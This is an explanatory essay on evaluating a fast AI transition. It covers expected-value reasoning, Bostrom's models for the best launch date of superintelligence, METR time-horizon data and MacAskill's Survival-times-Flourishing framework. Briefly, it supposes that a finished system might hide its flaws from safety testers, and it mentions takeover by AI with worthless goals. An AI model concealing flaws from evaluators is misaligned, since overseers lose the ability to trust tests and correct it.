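# Judging a rapid technological transition: expected value, wisdom, values and institutions

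## What is being judged, and what "cannot be quantified" can mean

A technological transition is the period in which a new technology changes how a society works and who holds power in it. The Industrial Revolution was one, and it took several generations. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring another within years, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how good such a change would be and how ready humanity is for it. One way to answer, taken from decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply each outcome's probability by its value, and compare the totals. Many people distrust this method because they think what matters most in a transition, such as wisdom or fair process, cannot be quantified. People use that phrase to make at least four different claims, and answering one often leaves the others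 unanswered.

The case for expecting a fast transition rests on growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, notes that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. When the paper appeared, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing hardware available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together those trends would let the number of AI "researchers" grow about 25-fold a year. Once AI systems do as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to that rate, and the paper concludes that a century of technological progress could follow in under ten years.

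### The outcome and the preparation

Observers can judge the outcome of a transition, meaning the state of the world it leads to, including who survives, how well they live, who rules them and what they can still change. They can also judge humanity's preparation, meaning what it did before and during the transition to meet it well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several examples. Governments could spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries to make it harder for any single group to seize power. Developers could build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before a crisis, and lawyers could start work on what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. Some preparation cannot be left for more capable AI to do later. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the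 winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

An outcome alone does not show how well a society prepared. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and an officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, had to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The outcome was good, but it does not follow that the world had prepared well for such a mistake. A society may also test its AI systems thoroughly, train its regulators and agree in advance on who decides, and still meet disaster through a flaw that no test available at the time could have exposed.

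A faster transition probably makes the outcome depend more on luck. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course. Technology can speed up while human thought and parliamentary calendars do not. The paper compares this to a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

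Preparation takes time, and in December 2026 there may be little of it left. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress with the "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates those times to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27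 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the slower rate the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the faster rate. If the faster rate held and a parliament took three years to pass a law, the law would come into force when horizons were a thousand times longer than when drafting began. Models have progressed less in judgement. METR also asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

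### Expected value

To judge a policy apart from luck, decision theorists look at the odds it creates before anyone knows how things turn out. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With outcomes numbered 1, 2 and so on, probabilities p and values v:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a government must choose between two policies for a powerful new AI system. The open policy lets any company deploy it at once. The guarded policy requires outside testing and an agreed emergency plan. There are two outcomes, a good transition worth 100 units and a catastrophe worth 0. The open policy gives an 80 percent chance of the good transition and the guarded policy gives 90 percent, but the guarded policy costs 5 units whichever outcome follows, because some benefits arrive late or never. (All these figures are invented.)

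| Policy | If the transition goes well | If catastrophe follows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.20 × 0 = 0 | 80 |
| Guarded | 0.90 × 95 = 85.5 | 0.10 × (−5) = −0.5 | 85 |

The guarded policy comes out 5 units ahead. Its expected value of 85 is only for ranking the policies, since the actual result will be 95 or −5. The ranking is also sensitive to the guarded policy's chance of success. At 85 percent the two policies would tie, and below that the open policy would be better.

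The example also quantifies the role of luck. The transition goes well 80% of the time under the open policy and 90% of the time under the guarded policy. A historian who learned only that it had gone well would have only weak evidence in favour of the guarded policy, by a factor of 1.125 (0.90 divided by 0.80).

### Large stakes, lasting choices and whose lives count

Calculating expected value is most useful when the stakes are large. If a good transition is worth 10,000 units instead of 100, and the guarded policy still sacrifices 5 units, the policy is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points. Few people have reliable intuitions about differences that small, but they are easy to account for by multiplying, provided the probabilities are credible.

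Expected value is more appealing when choices are irreversible. A city that builds a bad road can learn from it and build another, but nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. The same is true of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. People therefore have to compare their options in advance, when they can only consider a range of possible results. This is one reason why expected value is so common among longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

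The size of the stakes depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, count. On the impersonal view, all possible future lives count, including those that will exist only if we act in a certain way. Suppose that catastrophe means extinction, that the 100 units in the example measure what a good transition is worth to people alive today, and that a surviving humanity would live a thousand times as much life, of similar quality. The impersonal view then adds 100,000 units to the good outcome. To be worthwhile, a policy that sacrifices 5 units must raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points on the person-affecting view, and by about 0.005 points on the impersonal view.

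A transition changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations almost everyone born will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. In practice, the person-affecting view therefore counts mainly people who are already alive, since few others will "exist anyway". People alive today can lose a great deal from delay because they may die before the benefits come, whereas a few decades are a tiny fraction of a future that might last for millions of years. Two people who agree on every probability in the table can therefore disagree about the policy because they differ on whose interests count.

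### Four claims in one phrase

Sometimes "this cannot be quantified" means only that nobody has measured it yet. Until recently, this was true of how much AI speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

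Measuring something for the first time seldom settles an argument about it, because the measurement may capture something other than what mattered. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He estimates that, at an 80 percent success rate, agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google, while extrapolations from METR's benchmark give a figure 33 times the OpenAI one. The objection still has force at a 50 percent success rate, where OpenAI's data suggest that agents handle tasks of perhaps two or three hours in its own research, far short of 27 hours.

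The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level, at least for METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam argues that horizons in real work are also growing more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. A reanalysis of the benchmark cannot settle that, but more data from inside the companies could.

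A different complaint is that no single probability is justified. Take the chance that the transition ends with one small group in permanent control. There are no earlier AI transitions from which to calculate a frequency, and two well-informed people might differ by a factor of ten without either having made a mistake. Better measurement helps only a little here. It is more useful to work with an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single figure, and see whether the decision changes within it. Suppose the evidence shows only that the guarded policy has between an 86 and a 95 percent chance of success. Its expected value then lies between 81 and 90, always above the open policy's 80, so the government can choose between them without a more precise figure. If the range runs from 80 to 95 percent, the expected value lies between 75 and 90, and the calculation doesn't settle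 which policy is better. The government then needs a further rule, and the decision can depend on which rule it chooses. For example, if it considers only the lowest expected value in the range, it would choose the open policy.

"Cannot be quantified" can also mean that the goods at stake share no common scale. Suppose government by AI would add ten healthy years to every life but leave citizens with nothing important to decide. A critic might accept both effects as certain and still deny that any number of healthy years has the same value as self-government. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. This differs from finding the two futures equally good. If she thought they were equal, adding a month of healthy life to the future governed by AI should make her prefer it. If she still cannot rank them, she does not consider them equal. Better data or probability ranges will not change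 her view, because she already accepts the effects as certain. Her opponent has to argue that the two goods can be exchanged at some rate, perhaps by pointing to trade-offs she already makes between comfort and liberty. If that argument fails, both can settle for a partial ranking, in which one future is better than another only if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one.

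Finally, the judgment may concern how a decision was made rather than its outcome. Suppose a company deploys a system that it believes has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, without asking the billions of people who bear the risk. The catastrophe does not happen, and everyone grows richer. A person can still complain that she had a right to a say. Counting each violation of that right as a large negative value in the calculation would imply that one person's right should be violated to prevent two similar violations elsewhere, which many defenders of rights deny. Anyone replying to her has to argue on moral and political grounds, either that no such right exists or that it does and rules out certain options before the calculation starts.

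To find out which claim a speaker has in mind, it helps to grant her one thing at a time. Give her perfect measurements. If that does not satisfy her, give her agreed probabilities for every outcome. If she still objects, offer her an option that beats its rivals on every scale she cares about. Someone troubled by incommensurable goods then has nothing left to object to, and someone who defends a right to be consulted still does. (Plenty of people, of course, hold more than one of these positions at once.)

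### Five views

Nick Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give people now alive the most years of life, weighted by quality. William MacAskill includes the quality of the future by multiplying Survival, the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Sceptics about expected-value calculations hold that the expected value of choices with vast or remote consequences is undefined, or that nobody is in a position to know it. Pluralists and defenders of consent hold that a good transition must honour several values that do not reduce to one, and must be acceptable to the people who live through it. Some writers judge a society by its ability to steer its own course, which depends on whether its wisdom keeps up with its power.

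## Counting life-years: when to launch superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day. The strongest case for judging the transition by calculation starts from these deaths, because they continue for as long as humanity waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, to find the best launch date for people now alive.

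Bostrom is answering writers who would stop the technology, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone alive today will still die, most of them within decades. For this reason he rejects the comparison others have made to Russian roulette, where a person can stay safe by declining to play. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation is far more dangerous on the day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The best time to operate depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

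Bostrom argues that superintelligence could speed up medicine until doctors can reverse ageing. It might also help to prevent wars and engineered pandemics, so going without it also carries some existential risk. He takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone,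 launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Launching therefore increases life expectancy at any risk below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 the average person has left without launching.

The general form uses hazards, meaning annual death rates. If the hazard stays constant at m, average remaining life is 1/m. Let m₀ be the hazard before superintelligence and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be weights for how good a year of life is before and after. A year multiplied by its weight is a quality-adjusted life-year. Launching gives more of them when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, or

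x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

The tolerable risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent if later life is twice as good, and to 99.7 percent if it is ten times as good. The length of later life has a much larger effect. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life and left its quality unchanged, the tolerable risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent comes almost entirely from the assumption that success multiplies remaining life by 35. Anyone who simply maximises expected years would accept a very high risk of death for a gain that large. The same test would approve a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models allow for that reluctance.

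### How long to wait

Safety research can make a later launch less dangerous, so the more useful question is when to launch. Bostrom's timing model needs these quantities:

- t is the number of years until launch.
- m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form.

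The risk at launch is then p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), and expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years of life that follow.

At the best date, waiting slightly longer neither adds to expected life nor subtracts from it. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero, and dividing out the chance of being alive, leaves

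1 + r × p(t)/m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The left side is what a little more waiting gains, namely the time itself and a lower risk at launch. The right side is what it costs, because some people die before a launch that would have saved them. Multiplying by m₁ and collecting terms gives p(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Since p(t) is also p₀e^(−rt), the best launch time is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

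If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 20 percent a year, r is 0.223 and the bracket comes to 5.11. Its logarithm, 1.63, divided by 0.223 gives a wait of about 7.3 years, when the risk is about 9.8 percent. In the first year of waiting, safety work cuts the risk by 10 percentage points while 2.5 percent of people die, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. After seven years the risk is about 10.5 percent, and another year would cut it by only 2.1 points, about equal to the loss from deaths during that year. Expected remaining life is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 1,059 years with a launch after 7.3 years.

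The formula for the acceptable risk at launch does not include the starting risk, so someone who begins at 80 percent should launch at the same 9.8 percent, about two years later. Rival estimates of the danger therefore shift the date in this case less than one might expect. Moderate safety progress can justify a longer wait than very slow or very fast progress, because slow progress makes waiting nearly useless and fast progress soon brings the risk down to an acceptable level. For a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's model gives an immediate launch if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a wait of 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and a wait of 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent.

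The model assumes a constant death rate, which makes its launch date too early. Its hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age, so people can have an average of 40 years left even if far fewer die in the next decade than the model assumes. Putting 0.0075 into the formula for m₀ lengthens the wait in the worked case from 7.3 to 12.7 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 3 percent. The right answer is probably between the two, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

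### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The results below apply his formulas to the same case, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Wait (years) | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 7.3 | 9.8% |
| 3% annual discount | 7.8 | 8.7% |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good | 5.6 | 14.3% |
| 3% discount, later life ten times as good | 4.4 | 18.7% |
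| 3% discount, later life better without limit | 4.2 | 19.8% |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good, diminishing utility | 6.5 | 11.6% |

The discount here is a pure time preference: a year of life counts for less because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18, so success multiplies the value of life by 1.8 instead of 35. This has little effect on the wait in the table, because safety work is still reducing the risk quickly. It matters much more for the choice between launching now and never launching, where the tolerable risk drops from 97 to 44 percent. With a 50 percent risk and no prospect of making the launch safer, the best choice changes from launching at once in Bostrom's undiscounted model to never launching in his discounted one.

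The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the optimal wait, but only up to a point. Once the later life is worth vastly more than the present one, nearly all that matters is the chance of reaching it. Waiting lowers that chance because people die in the meantime, and raises it because safety work reduces the risk. Improving the later life further scales both effects equally. An immediate launch is therefore never best when the risk exceeds (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. In the worked case this limit is 19.8 percent, so even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a 50 percent risk.

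The quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives figures for a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. If life after launch is no better than life before it, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the optimal wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

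Bostrom uses diminishing utility to represent the person who refuses the coin flip. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom values x discounted, quality-adjusted years at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution. He takes γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics. Including diminishing utility adds about a year to the wait before launch.

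### A pause at the end, with tests

Safety work is unlikely to advance at a steady rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers have to study its weaker predecessors. Once a deployable system exists, they can study it directly and use it to speed up their work, at least until they have solved the easier problems. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months after that point, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on.

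Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is now 50 percent, and it falls by 5 percent a year until the system arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, exactly as long as the fast safety progress lasts, and the risk at launch is about 20 percent. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, although the risk at launch would be 26 percent. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on his schedule of safety progress, for which he gives reasons but no data. Having the completed system to study would help testers less if it hid its flaws from them.

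The death rate during the pause also matters. If effective anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, fewer people would die during the pause, and in the same scenario the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because medical trials take time, while AI just short of superintelligence might soon help people to make bioweapons or set off a major war.

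In another version, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is. Seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, are initially equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests expose very dangerous systems but are poor at telling moderate risks apart, because a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. They are still useful. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. Where a deployable system already exists and safety work progresses somewhat faster later in the pause, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing can be launched sooner. The best strategy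 is then a policy for responding to test results rather than a launch date fixed in advance.

### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country can wait for a safer launch, but a seventy-year-old with cancer may not live to see one. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, should therefore tend to favour an earlier launch than people who weigh all benefits equally. Bostrom gives no figures for this effect, which depends on who counts as worse off. If having few years left counts as a misfortune, benefits to old people get extra weight and the best date is earlier.

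The best launch date is later, perhaps much later, if a person has had a full life by about seventy and gains little from living longer. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, while the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view because people who hold it may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which successful superintelligence would remove. He adds that many old people highly value the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

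### Where preparation enters

These equations represent preparation only through the level of extinction risk, the rate at which it falls, and the tests that reveal it. One society might spend seven years training regulators and agreeing on how to share power, while another spends them on a secret military project. If engineers in both reduce the risk equally fast, the equations give both societies the same launch date and expected value.

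The weight q₁, for how good life is after launch, could reflect the difference between them. But Bostrom holds it fixed however people use the time before launch, and because the effect of quality levels off, raising q₁ hardly changes the best launch date. If instead each year of preparation raised the expected quality of life after launch by 3 percent, then without discounting, the gain would more than make up for the 2.5 percent of people who die each year in the model. Waiting would remain worthwhile for as long as the improvement continued, even after the risk of extinction had reached zero.

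When Bostrom considers how a pause would work in practice, he relies on judgement instead of calculation. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Companies may spend their effort on box-ticking to comply with rules, or developers may move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work into military hands, while enforcement without exemptions might require a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose. Computing hardware may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent.

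Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to these dangers, though any of them could outweigh the benefit of the few months or years of delay that are optimal in the models. He also compares kinds of pause qualitatively. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. When he wrote, though, any lead was a matter of months. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more of the dangers on his list, and a worldwide prohibition would be the most likely to become permanent.

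Bostrom also says that the value of safety tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the model, they always are. Whether a real company would hold back a profitable system after a failed test depends on its institutions and its competitors, and the paper's equations include neither. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

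### What people want besides more years

A quality-adjusted life-year measures how long and how well a person lives, but people also care about other things. Commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He considers it paternalistic to tell people who would refuse that they are confused about what they want, and complains that *Optimal Timing* never mentions consent.

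Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He said it may be one component of a more complex ethics, and that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study its components one at a time. On the particular wishes, he said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also said that most people do not understand the devices they already use, and that AI might explain the world to them better.

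The reply about parents and children works only for relatives who are already alive. It does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom agreed would need a separate analysis of existential risk. Another commenter argued that this wish is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about human extinction in plain terms did not find it uniquely bad.

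A concern for humanity's survival would not have to be very strong to change the date. In the worked case, waiting 15 years instead of 7.3 lowers expected remaining life from about 1,059 to 958 years and cuts the risk of extinction from 9.8 to 1.8 percent. People who would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan for that reduction in risk should wait about twice the model's optimal delay. This seems a more serious problem for the result than any of the refinements Bostrom tries, most of which change the date in this case by no more than two or three years.

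Häggström also objects to Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people. Bostrom built much of his reputation on the impersonal view, and as he notes in the new paper, he showed in 2003 that on that view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely what one perspective implies. He thinks Bostrom should answer for publishing this analysis first and postponing the impersonal one. Bostrom writes in a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the impersonal analysis might never get done.

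Philosophers commonly work out what follows from views they do not hold, and Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract. The charge applies more strongly to sentences that omit the restriction, such as the claim in his conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Clark (2026) introduced the paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

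## Putting the quality of the future into the calculation

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued from the impersonal view for accepting long delays. He wrote that anyone who wants to maximise expected total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". If a surviving civilisation would last a billion years with the same level of wellbeing throughout, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth ten million years of its existence.

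Bostrom later condensed the argument into a rule of thumb he called maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between a mediocre OK outcome and a magnificent one. This would be justified if likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between, and nothing we did could move the future outside those two clusters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, calls this assumption Dichotomy.

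Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in quality. But he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best path over time. One reason is that people who become vastly richer run out of selfish uses for their money, so even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend most of it that way. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may have mistaken ideas of the good, and might spend the surplus on endless temples to a favoured god. A permanent dictator might also learn what is morally best and not care. Their most persuasive argument is that different groups may divide the resources of space between them. If some groups use their share well and others waste it, the future could have any value between the two clusters, and a small change in each group's share would make it slightly better or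 worse.

### Survival times Flourishing

If OK outcomes differ widely in value, the calculation needs a second number. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) multiplies Survival by Flourishing. Survival is the probability that humanity gets through this century without extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless goals. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Phil Trammell, derives the formula by giving extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. The derivation leaves out the risk of catastrophe after 2100, on the assumption that nobody can affect that risk now, in which case it scales the value of every option equally.

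For illustration, MacAskill puts Survival at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, which he says is close to his own view.

| Change | Survival × Flourishing | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | |
| Remove all risk to Survival | 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Raise Flourishing to 12.5% | 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Raise Flourishing to 100% | 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.80 | 0.72 |

Solving the problem of Flourishing completely would gain 36 times as much as solving the problem of Survival completely. Raising Flourishing by 2.5 percentage points would do as much good as removing every risk to Survival.

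The ratio of 36 is the odds of Survival (0.80/0.20 = 4) divided by the odds of Flourishing (0.10/0.90 = 1/9), so it is very sensitive to both estimates. It falls to 1.9 if Survival is 65 percent and Flourishing is 50 percent, and rises to 9,801 if they are 99 and 1 percent. If the two estimates are equal, the problems are equally large. Someone who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving, and expects survivors to achieve half of what they could, should consider Survival the bigger problem by a factor of nine.

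MacAskill (2025) accepts in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the first post in the series, that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. He cites superforecasters who put the risk of extinction this century at 1 percent, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put total existential risk at 16 percent. One commenter objected that people who spend their careers on AI alignment are far more pessimistic, and another replied that pessimists are more likely to choose that career.

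### Why one mistake could cost so much

In the second essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a low estimate of how much of its possible value a future without catastrophe would have. Few people would guess a figure as low as a tenth. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90 percent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. They measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as a best feasible one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

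MacAskill and finm describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like, in a peaceful world with restored nature and very little animal suffering. Most of us would surely prefer this for certain to a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. By their measure, that preference means common-sense utopia is worth more than 10 percent of the best feasible future. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they say that they share the intuition but think it is mistaken.

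Their main evidence is historical. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often not even the victims saw these as wrong. A rich and contented society could make errors just as large, such as owning conscious digital minds as if they were ordinary software. If it gave them the vote instead, they might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. The authors do not say which choice is right, and they argue that often no option is acceptable under every reasonable moral view.

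They therefore suggest treating the value of the future as a product of factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, instead of a sum. A high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another in a sum, but a single score near zero brings the whole product close to zero. In their example, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is 0.03, so the product is only 0.021. A world of happy, free clones might be like this if diversity matters, and so might the life of someone who has everything except relief from severe depression.

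One toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 0.64, so the average future is roughly 5 percent as valuable. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. For example, if society could keep every factor above one half, the expected value would rise to 0.24.

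The independence of the five factors matters just as much. If they always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high, even though no factor would be better on average. Wiser decision-making might have this effect, since a society that is good at correcting one kind of moral error may be good at correcting others. A dictatorship might also have this effect, because a single ruler is more likely to get everything right or everything wrong. MacAskill acknowledged this in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* and said he was torn between centralised and decentralised power.

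The number of factors matters too. Commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if there are very many, a society that corrects one will still get others wrong, and the future will remain close to worthless. It would then be better to protect the worlds in which good reasoning and bargaining get nearly everything right. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argued instead that hundreds of factors would make Flourishing astronomically more important than Survival. That argument is based on how much value would be missing, but Shulman's question of how much of it anyone could recover seems the better guide to what to do.

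The same critic points out that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, so the toy model excludes futures worse than extinction. This omission is serious because, if the future were bad on average, raising Survival would lower the expected value. Forethought's supplement assumes that Flourishing is positive. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely.

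### When safety costs too much

Many policies affect both the chance of survival and what survivors get. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The label x marks the action and b marks a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes expected value by

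(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe and is the only term maxipok includes. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

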